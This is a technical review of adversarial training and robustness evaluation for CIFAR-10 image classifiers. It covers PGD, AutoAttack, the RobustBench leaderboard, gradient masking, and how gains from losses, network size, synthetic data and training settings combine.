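# Combining loss functions, model size, data and training changes to improve adversarial robustness

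## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still have no robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0.00% once an attacker may make small changes to them. The main remedy is adversarial training, which generates altered images against the current model at each training step and trains the model on them. On the most common test, the best score under attack has risen from about 44% in 2018 to about 74%, mostly through many modest changes to training. Whether the separate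 gains add up depends on what the score measures.

### Small changes that alter the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, showed that they could change a network's prediction by adding an imperceptible perturbation to a test image. They called the altered images adversarial examples. They used an optimiser to compute the perturbation for each image, rather than adding random noise. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

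An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool a classifier, so robustness is defined for a limited set of permitted changes, called the threat model. Most of the results in this field concern CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the standard threat model, the attacker can change each number by at most 8 in either direction, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range. The ℓ∞ norm of a list of numbers is the largest absolute value in it, so the limit on a perturbation δ is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

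*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs and every weight has magnitude m, an attacker who changes each input by 8/255, about 3% of its range, in the direction that raises the score increases it by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by less than 2m. A real network is not a weighted sum, but the arithmetic explains how thousands of invisible changes can have a large effect when they all push the score the same way.

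### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, y for its correct label and ε for the limit on the size of the change δ. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The trainer then chooses parameters that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimization. Setting δ to zero gives ordinary training.

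The inner problem is NP-hard, so in practice trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up the perturbation in small steps. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the permitted range back into it.

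For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection only clips each colour value so that it stays within the limit of its original value and within the valid range. Suppose the step size is 2 and the limit is 8, on the 0–255 scale. One value started at 120, is now 127 and has a positive gradient. The step raises it to 129, which is 9 away from the original, so the projection lowers it to 128. Another value started at 250 and is now 254. The step raises it to 256, which is within the limit but above the maximum colour value, so the projection lowers it to 255. A third value started at 60, is now 55 and has a negative gradient. The step lowers it to 53, which the projection leaves unchanged because it is only 7 away from the original.

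Mądry and colleagues started each attack at a random point within the limit and took seven steps of size 2. They also tried training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which needs less computation because it takes a single step of the full size ε. At this limit, the network learned to handle only the narrow range of images that one step produces and had no robustness against PGD. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten steps (PGD-10) and saw no significant improvement from taking more.

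PGD may not find anything close to the worst-case change to an image, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was roughly right for adversarially trained models, though it overestimated their robustness by a few percentage points.

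### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Ideal robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted change, but nobody can compute this for a network of useful size. Researchers therefore run attacks and report robust accuracy as the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This figure is an upper bound on the ideal robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower it. Other methods prove a lower bound, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes them from its benchmark because the proven bounds are often far below the true value.

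A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported that the same CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

Those ten points come from attacks that stop too early. Gradient masking can distort a measurement far more. It leaves an attack without a useful gradient to follow, so weak attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some passed the image through an operation with no derivative. Others added randomness, which makes any single gradient misleading, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.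 Athalye and colleagues designed attacks for each obstacle and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. They judged that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask gradients.

Masking can also arise from something as dull as the scale of a network's outputs. Write z for the raw scores that the network gives the classes and p for the probabilities computed from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

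$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms in the loss gradient become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant produces this certainty without changing any predictions. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published model that kept 79.67% accuracy under a strong gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% once they added other kinds of attack.

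Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, gradient-free attacks that beat gradient-based ones, and attacks that fail on some images even with unlimited perturbations. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence can show none of the signs and still owe its score to masking.

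Evaluations can also overestimate the robustness of adversarially trained models, sometimes by enough to reverse a comparison. Gowal and colleagues trained one network to resist attacks on the usual cross-entropy loss and another to resist attacks on the margin loss, the gap between the scores of the best wrong class and the right one. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the margin-loss network was more accurate, at 54.72% against 53.87%. Under their strongest set of attacks, it was less accurate, at 48.79% against 50.80%. They found a larger discrepancy with MART, a training loss that treats misclassified images differently from the rest. The accuracy of one large MART model fell from 71.08% under PGD-20 to 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

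### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a defence's robustness score would no longer depend on how skilfully its developers attacked it or how hard they tried. AutoAttack is now the standard test. It combines four attacks and requires no tuning by the user.

Two of them are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at fixed points over 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stalled, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that compares differences between raw scores,

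$$\frac{z_w - z_y}{a - c}$$

where w is the wrong class with the highest score, and a and c are the highest and third-highest scores of all the classes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio as it was, so the masking by scale no longer works. AutoAttack uses a targeted form that tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn. The remaining two attacks work on other principles. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

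An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different attacks matters because each performs badly on some models. On one model in the trials, the cross-entropy version did 89 percentage points worse than the best of the other attacks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models without random components, and came within 0.03 points for the other. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models, and one defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and several defences that had been reported as better turned out to be weaker.

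Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. RobustBench applies it to CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark in the field. RobustBench's founders wanted a fixed set of attacks to give reliable scores, so they excluded models whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, models with any randomness in their predictions, and models that run an optimisation loop each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues reasoned that such designs often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness, and that testing them properly requires an attack written for each one. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard. The maintainers do accept models with provable robustness.

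A leaderboard entry needs a public paper and, unless the listing is provisional, the trained model, on which the maintainers rerun AutoAttack. They mark models trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage. If another attack lowers accuracy further than AutoAttack does, they list that figure too. They also flag a score as doubtful when Square Attack lowers it by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a search that doesn't use gradients should find little that those attacks missed. This rule was prompted by a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide to deterministic, adversarially trained classifiers under one narrow threat model, but it doesn't certify that a model is safe in use.

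### Adding up the gains

A recipe is the full set of choices behind one trained model. Researchers have improved recipes by changing the loss that training minimises, the network, the data and the training procedure. The best-known change to the loss is TRADES, which adds a penalty for predictions that shift under attack to the loss on clean images, with a factor β setting the penalty's weight. Changes to the network alter its depth, width or components, often starting from WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the base width. Changes to the data add training images, either real ones collected elsewhere or synthetic ones from a generative model. Changes to the training procedure affect how the optimisation runs or which parameters are kept at the end. In weight averaging, for example, the final model uses a running average of the parameters instead of their last values.

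Let R₀ be the robust accuracy of a baseline recipe and Rᵢ its robust accuracy after change i alone. The single-change gain is gᵢ = Rᵢ − R₀, in percentage points. For two changes made together, the interaction is whatever the separate gains fail to predict:

$$I_{ij} = (R_{ij}-R_0) - (g_i+g_j)$$

For a recipe with a whole set S of changes,

$$R_S \approx R_0 + \sum_{i\in S} g_i + \sum_{i<j} I_{ij}$$

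with further terms if three or more changes affect one another jointly. The additive picture is the claim that the interactions are small enough to drop, so that the baseline plus the sum of the single-change gains comes close to the combined score.

In a hypothetical example, the baseline is 50%, change A alone adds 2 points, and change B alone adds 3. If the gains add up, using both changes would give 55%.

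| Kind of pair | A and B together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 55.0% | 0 |
| Overlapping | 53.5% | −1.5 |
| Mutually reinforcing | 57.0% | +2.0 |

Two changes might overlap because both fix the same problem, such as overfitting. They might reinforce each other if, say, only a larger network can make use of more data. When changes overlap, the gain credited to each also depends on the order in which they are added. In the middle row, a researcher who adds A first records 2 points for A and 1.5 for B, while one who adds B first records 3 points for B and 0.5 for A. A table that adds changes one after another therefore can't show whether their gains are additive. Testing that requires all four models, which are the baseline, one with each change alone, and one with both.

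Gowal and colleagues credited their 2020 record to "an accumulation of small factors", which fits the view that the gains add up but would also fit considerable overlap between them. Training noise makes the two hard to tell apart. Ten runs of their CIFAR-10 baseline gave a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23. If that is a standard deviation, and the other recipes vary as much, an interaction computed from four single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.46 points, so an apparent overlap of half a point could easily be due to chance.

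## What the public leaderboard shows, 2018 to 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, all scored with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255 or very close to it. Each team chose its own loss, network, data and training procedure, and most changed several of these at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. But many pairs of models share a network or a source of images, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each kind of change improves robustness.

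### From 44% to 74%

The WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top entry, a WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has 73.71%. The table below shows how the record rose between these two models and dates each model by its paper's publication. When RobustBench lists several figures for a model, the table uses the lowest. The last column covers only models trained solely on CIFAR-10's training images.

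| End of year | Record | Model holding the record | Record without added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WRN-34-10 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WRN-28-10, extra real images | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | WRN-70-16, extra real images | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | WRN-70-16, extra real images | 57.71% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | unchanged | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | modified WRN-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 58.04% |
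| 2024 | 73.71% | WRN-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 58.09% |

The record for models trained without added images rose by 13.1 points up to the end of 2020 and by less than one point over the next four years. The overall record rose by another 7.8 points over those four years. Every model in the current top ten either was trained on 20 million to 300 million synthetic images or builds on a network that was. This is easy to miss on the leaderboard, because its "extra data" mark applies only to real images, while synthetic ones appear in a note under the title.

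The leaderboard seems not to have changed since 2024. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, counts the same 98 models, the newest of which dates from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' model first.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% (74.94% in its detailed results) for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. This score isn't on the leaderboard, and unlisted scores can come from lighter tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for instance, used a quarter of the test images and three of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Wu and colleagues reported a full AutoAttack result, so 74.97% is probably close to what the leaderboard's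 maintainers would find, but it is the team's own measurement.

### One network, many ways of training it

Twenty of the listed models use WRN-34-10 and no added images. Their scores run from 0.26% to 58.04%, so the choice of training method alone can decide whether this network has any robustness at all. Four of them mark the progress of the loss and the training procedure:

| Method | Year | Robust accuracy | Step |
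|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 2018 | 44.04% | |
| TRADES | 2019 | 53.08% | +9.04 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2020 | 56.17% | +3.09 |
| Decoupled KL loss | 2024 | 57.09% | +0.92 |

Adversarial weight perturbation trains the model to withstand small harmful changes to its own parameters as well as to the image. The decoupled KL loss reworks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses to measure how far predictions shift under attack. The result with this loss is lower than the 58.04% that *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* had already reached with the same network in 2022.

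The large TRADES step is slightly overstated because that model was tested at a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that a smaller network's accuracy was 54.11% at 7/255 and 49.12% at 8/255. At that rate, the easier limit would account for only about half a point of the nine-point step.

RobustBench doesn't list the loss, optimiser settings or length of training behind each score, so the three points between TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation may include the effects of other changes. Even if weight perturbation accounts for the whole gain, other methods that prevent robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training, might produce part of it too. Based on its experiments, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the benefit of weight perturbation mainly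 to suppressing this overfitting. Large perturbations lowered even the best accuracy the network reached.

The gains from adversarial weight perturbation and extra images may overlap. A WRN-28-10 from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), trained with extra real images, scored 59.53%. A WRN-28-10 from the adversarial weight perturbation paper, also trained with extra real images, scored 60.04%. That difference is half a point, compared with three points on WRN-34-10 without extra images. The smaller difference is consistent with overlapping gains, but the evidence is weak because the two comparisons use different networks and include only four models from three papers.

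### More images, better images and larger networks

The best comparisons for added images come from three recipes, each applied to networks of different sizes. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added 1 million synthetic images, and Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 100 million. Wang and colleagues (2023) used a better generator, with 20 million images for the WRN-28-10 and 50 million for the WRN-70-16. The table also includes the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 without added images. PreActResNet-18 is a much smaller network with 18 layers.

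| Added images | PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million from a better generator | | 67.31% | 70.69% |

On WRN-70-16, the first million images appear to add 7.1 points, the next 99 million only 1.9, and the better generator 4.6, with half as many images. None of these steps isolates the images completely. Rebuffi and colleagues also changed the data augmentation, the random alterations that trainers make to images so that the network sees more variety. The 7.1 points therefore mix two changes to the data. The step from 1 million to 100 million images coincides with longer training. According to the settings that Wu and colleagues compiled, the WRN-70-16 with 1 million images trained for 800 epochs and the one with 100 million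 for 2,000. (An epoch is nominally one pass through the training set.)

The effect of the better generator is easier to isolate on WRN-70-16, where both models trained for 2,000 epochs with 1,024 images per update, though other settings may differ. On WRN-28-10, Wang and colleagues also doubled the number of images per update and trained for 2,400 epochs, so the generator may not explain the whole gain. Their WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters, yet it scores higher than the WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 100 million images from the older generator.

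The grid also allows a crude test of whether the gains from more images and larger networks simply add up. If they do, going from 1 million to 100 million images should help every network equally. The gains are 1.8 points for PreActResNet-18, 2.7 for WRN-28-10 and 1.9 for WRN-70-16. They don't rise or fall steadily with network size, and they differ so little that training noise could explain much of the variation.

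Larger networks gained less when teams added no images to the training data. Three of these teams submitted both a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide, and the wider network gained only 0.7 to 0.8 points each time. A fourth, using a method called LAS-AT, gained 1.35 points by going from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16. Five recipes that added real or synthetic images have entries for both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, and the larger network gained 2.3 to 3.5 points.

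Without added images, increasing size does help smaller networks. In two recipes, replacing an 18-layer network with WRN-34-10 raised robust accuracy by 5.3 and 7.0 points. This suggests that CIFAR-10's own images are enough for networks up to roughly the size of WRN-34-10, and that larger networks need more images to improve robust accuracy further. If so, adding images and increasing network size together would gain more than the sum of their separate effects over part of the range, and about the sum over the rest. Controlled experiments are needed to check this pattern because the two recipes started from different 18-layer networks, only one of which was ResNet-18.

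### Which changes moved the record, and when

Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points between the oldest and newest records, in three stages. In the first, it rose by 13.1 points from the WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues to the 2020 WRN-70-16 trained without added images. The loss, the training procedure and the network all changed during this stage. Network size probably contributed little at the upper end, since the best WRN-34-10 scored slightly higher than the WRN-70-16 two years later.

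The 2023 WRN-70-16 from Wang and colleagues scored 13.6 points higher than that earlier model, which used the same network. Added images and the changes that came with them are the most likely cause of most of this gain.

The last 3.0 points, up to the top entry, are the hardest to attribute to any one change. Compared with Wang and colleagues, Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network, six times as many images and five times as many epochs. They also used a better generator, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a measure of how far synthetic images are from real ones) of 1.65 instead of 1.82. Longer training alone may explain a good part of the gain. When Wu and colleagues trained their large vision transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000, on the same 50 million images that Wang and colleagues used, it improved from 72.17% to 74.97%. A transformer may benefit more from long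 training than a Wide ResNet does, so this 2.8-point gain can't be applied directly to Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

Because the changes were added one after another, the credit each receives depends on their order. If the extra images had come before TRADES and weight perturbation, they might have received some of the credit.

### Selection and tuning

Each leaderboard entry requires a paper, and people seldom write papers about changes that didn't help. The leaderboard therefore contains few failed attempts, and the gains estimated from it are probably too high on average. Each entry is also a single trained model, and repeated runs of one recipe can differ by a few tenths of a point. The rise from 58.04% to 58.09% in the record without added images is too small to show a real improvement.

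Teams also choose settings based on test-set accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried five values of β, the weight of the TRADES penalty, and measured test accuracy under AutoAttack for each. Accuracy ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%, and the team used the best value for its CIFAR-10 models. In their ResNet-18 experiments, Amini and colleagues kept the network from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Each such choice may add only a fraction of a point, but many improvements on the leaderboard are no larger.

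A method can also exploit weaknesses in AutoAttack, even if its designers don't intend it to. MeanSparse is the clearest example near the top of the list. Amini and colleagues took networks that other teams had already trained and inserted an extra operation before each activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to its intermediate values. For each channel (one of the parallel sets of values inside a layer), they computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images. The operation then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

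$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose μ is 0.5, σ is 0.4 and α is 0.25, so the band extends 0.1 on either side of the mean. A value of 0.57 becomes 0.5, while a value of 0.65 is unchanged. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. The operation raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%.

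Inside the band, however, the output is constant and its gradient is zero, so this is gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this and tested whether the improvement was real. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under the gradient-free Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30% at α = 0.2. They also wrote an attack that penalised changes to values inside the band, to focus it on changes the operation couldn't block. Accuracy was 53.56% under this attack, compared with 53.89% under ordinary 50-step PGD, and was still two points above the unmodified network.

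But that attack avoided the blocked values instead of recovering their missing gradients, and Amini and colleagues tried it only on the small network. The RobustBench entry includes a stronger test, which combines AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it replaces the troublesome operation with a function that has a usable gradient when the attack computes gradients. Under this attack, the modified WRN-94-16's accuracy fell to 73.10%, which is 0.6 points below the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench therefore ranks it second, but *VanillaBench* uses the 75.28% figure and calls it the most robust model.

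The same reversal occurred in two other entries that add a component to an existing network:

| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block on WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Evaluators attacked that model by transferring adversarial examples generated on the original network. In all three cases, a gain of one to five points measured with AutoAttack became a loss.

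Croce and colleagues foresaw that new defences might adapt to AutoAttack and invited outside researchers to submit stronger attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes research into AutoAttack's weaknesses as scarce, although Tramèr and colleagues had noted in 2020 that it overestimated robustness in several cases. For 82 of the 98 listed models, the AutoAttack score is still the lowest on record. Those scores could be accurate, or it could be that nobody has tried a stronger attack on those models.

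Of the other 16 models, 11 use the recipes of Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues, who ran an additional attack called MultiTargeted that lowered the scores by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five are the three in the table, an ensemble of two networks, and a network with an unusual activation function. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 11 points. AutoAttack thus seems reliable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, including those in the comparisons of loss, images and size above, but much less reliable for models with an added component that interferes with gradients.

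## Controlled experiments on the loss and the training procedure

Controlled experiments alter one element of a training recipe and hold the rest fixed, so they can isolate the effect of that change in a way that leaderboard comparisons cannot. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 models for a 2020 study of this kind. The better losses and training procedures each raised robust accuracy by about one point. Ordinary settings that papers rarely discuss, such as the strength of weight decay, can change it by more than that.

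### The baseline and its noise

Gowal and colleagues' baseline is a WRN-28-10 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold halfway and again three-quarters of the way through training. A second baseline adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs from a large web collection, which an ordinary classifier labels. It uses larger batches and fewer updates. Ten runs with the extra images gave a robust accuracy of 58.41% ± 0.25, compared with 50.80% ± 0.23 without them.

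For every other setting, they trained two models and kept the one that did better against a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images. They then measured its robust accuracy on the full test set with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and the MultiTargeted attack. Keeping the better of two runs slightly favours the changed setting, by at most about 0.13 points if the ± figures are standard deviations. Chance variation is a bigger problem. A gain measured from one model has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so gains below half a point are hard to distinguish from chance.

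| Change to the baseline | Gain on CIFAR-10 alone | Gain with extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART loss | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Training radius of 8.8/255 | +0.85 | +0.31 |
| Training radius of 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| Weight averaging, best of nine decay rates | +1.51 | +0.73 |
| Label smoothing, best of five strengths | +0.45 | +0.48 |

The two columns nearly match for TRADES and label smoothing, so their gains roughly add to the gain from extra images. The other gains shrink by half or more with extra images, and MART's disappears. Only the MART difference is far larger than the noise, but the pattern is consistent with extra images and some of these changes partly fixing the same problem.

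### Robust overfitting and early stopping

All these gains are in addition to the gain from early stopping, because Gowal and colleagues always kept the parameters that gave the best validation result during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed how much early stopping matters by repeating the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues, with learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training images was still decreasing.

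Ordinary training rarely causes such a decline. Networks can fit their training images perfectly and still improve on new ones, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues called the decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the attack limit was 4/255. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the decline and lowered the peak. Wider networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still fell afterwards.

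Early stopping avoids the decline without changing how the network learns. Researchers set some images aside, measure robust accuracy on them at intervals during training, and keep the parameters that score highest. With 1,000 training images set aside, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy, which leaks information from the test set, gave 53.3%.

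Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the same kind of network. Cutout hides a square patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. An ℓ1 penalty adds the parameters' absolute values to the loss, and weight decay penalises their squares.

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at end of training | At best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% |
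| Weight decay, tuned | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

None of the first four remedies did as well at the end of training as early stopping did. Combined with early stopping, the best of them improved on the 53.3% peak by only 0.4 points. The gains overlap because early stopping had already dealt with the problem these remedies address. Extra images raised the peak by 6.5 points, so they must do more than prevent the late decline.

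### TRADES against plain adversarial training

Plain adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy loss on attacked images only. TRADES applies that loss to the clean image and adds its penalty, weighted by β:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x, and p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes. It is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they diverge.

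Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6 the TRADES loss is about 1.46. The loss in plain adversarial training would be 0.51. The TRADES penalty doesn't depend on the correct label. If the network classified the cat as a dog with equal confidence before and after the attack, the penalty would be zero, and only the clean loss would push it towards the right answer.

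Rice and colleagues doubted that TRADES was any better than plain adversarial training with early stopping. The published TRADES model had 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, but its training had stopped just after the first drop in the learning rate. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same test used for the published model. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent algorithms. Gowal and colleagues disagreed, because TRADES was still about a point more accurate when both methods used early stopping and were tested against stronger attacks.

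A difference in settings probably explains much of this disagreement. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noticed that TRADES used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, while Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. They trained a WRN-34-10 with each loss at each value and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | Gain from TRADES |
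|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 48.72% | 50.94% | +2.22 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.19% | 53.83% | +1.64 |

TRADES outperforms plain training at either weight decay value. But plain training with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one by 1.25 points, and Rice and colleagues made this kind of comparison. The original TRADES code also handled batch normalization, which rescales a network's intermediate values, differently while generating attacks. With that detail restored, TRADES reached 51.54%, still below 52.19%.

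In the same four models, raising the weight decay alone adds 3.47 points and using TRADES alone adds 2.22, for a sum of 5.69. Doing both adds 5.11, about 0.6 points less than the sum. On the wider WRN-34-20, the shortfall is 1.2 points. The 0.6-point shortfall could be chance, but the larger one is harder to explain that way.

On the leaderboard, the TRADES entry is nine points above the model of Mądry and colleagues on the same network, but in these controlled comparisons the loss adds only one to two points. Early stopping probably accounts for much of the rest.

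The gain from TRADES also depends on how training generates its adversarial examples. TRADES normally generates them by maximising the divergence. When Gowal and colleagues maximised the cross-entropy loss instead, robust accuracy rose from 51.91% to 52.76% with CIFAR-10 alone but fell from 59.45% to 58.98% with extra images.

### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one simple step is

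$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L + \lambda\theta)$$

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a coefficient λ of 5 × 10⁻⁴, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.005% per step. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods. Four used λ = 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine used 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴. The methods also differed in training length, from 30 to 300 epochs, and in batch size, from 32 to 256 images.

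On a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training, increasing λ from the lowest of these values to the highest raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19% and accuracy under PGD-10 by more than seven points. Clean accuracy barely changed, so tuning λ on clean images would not have revealed the effect.

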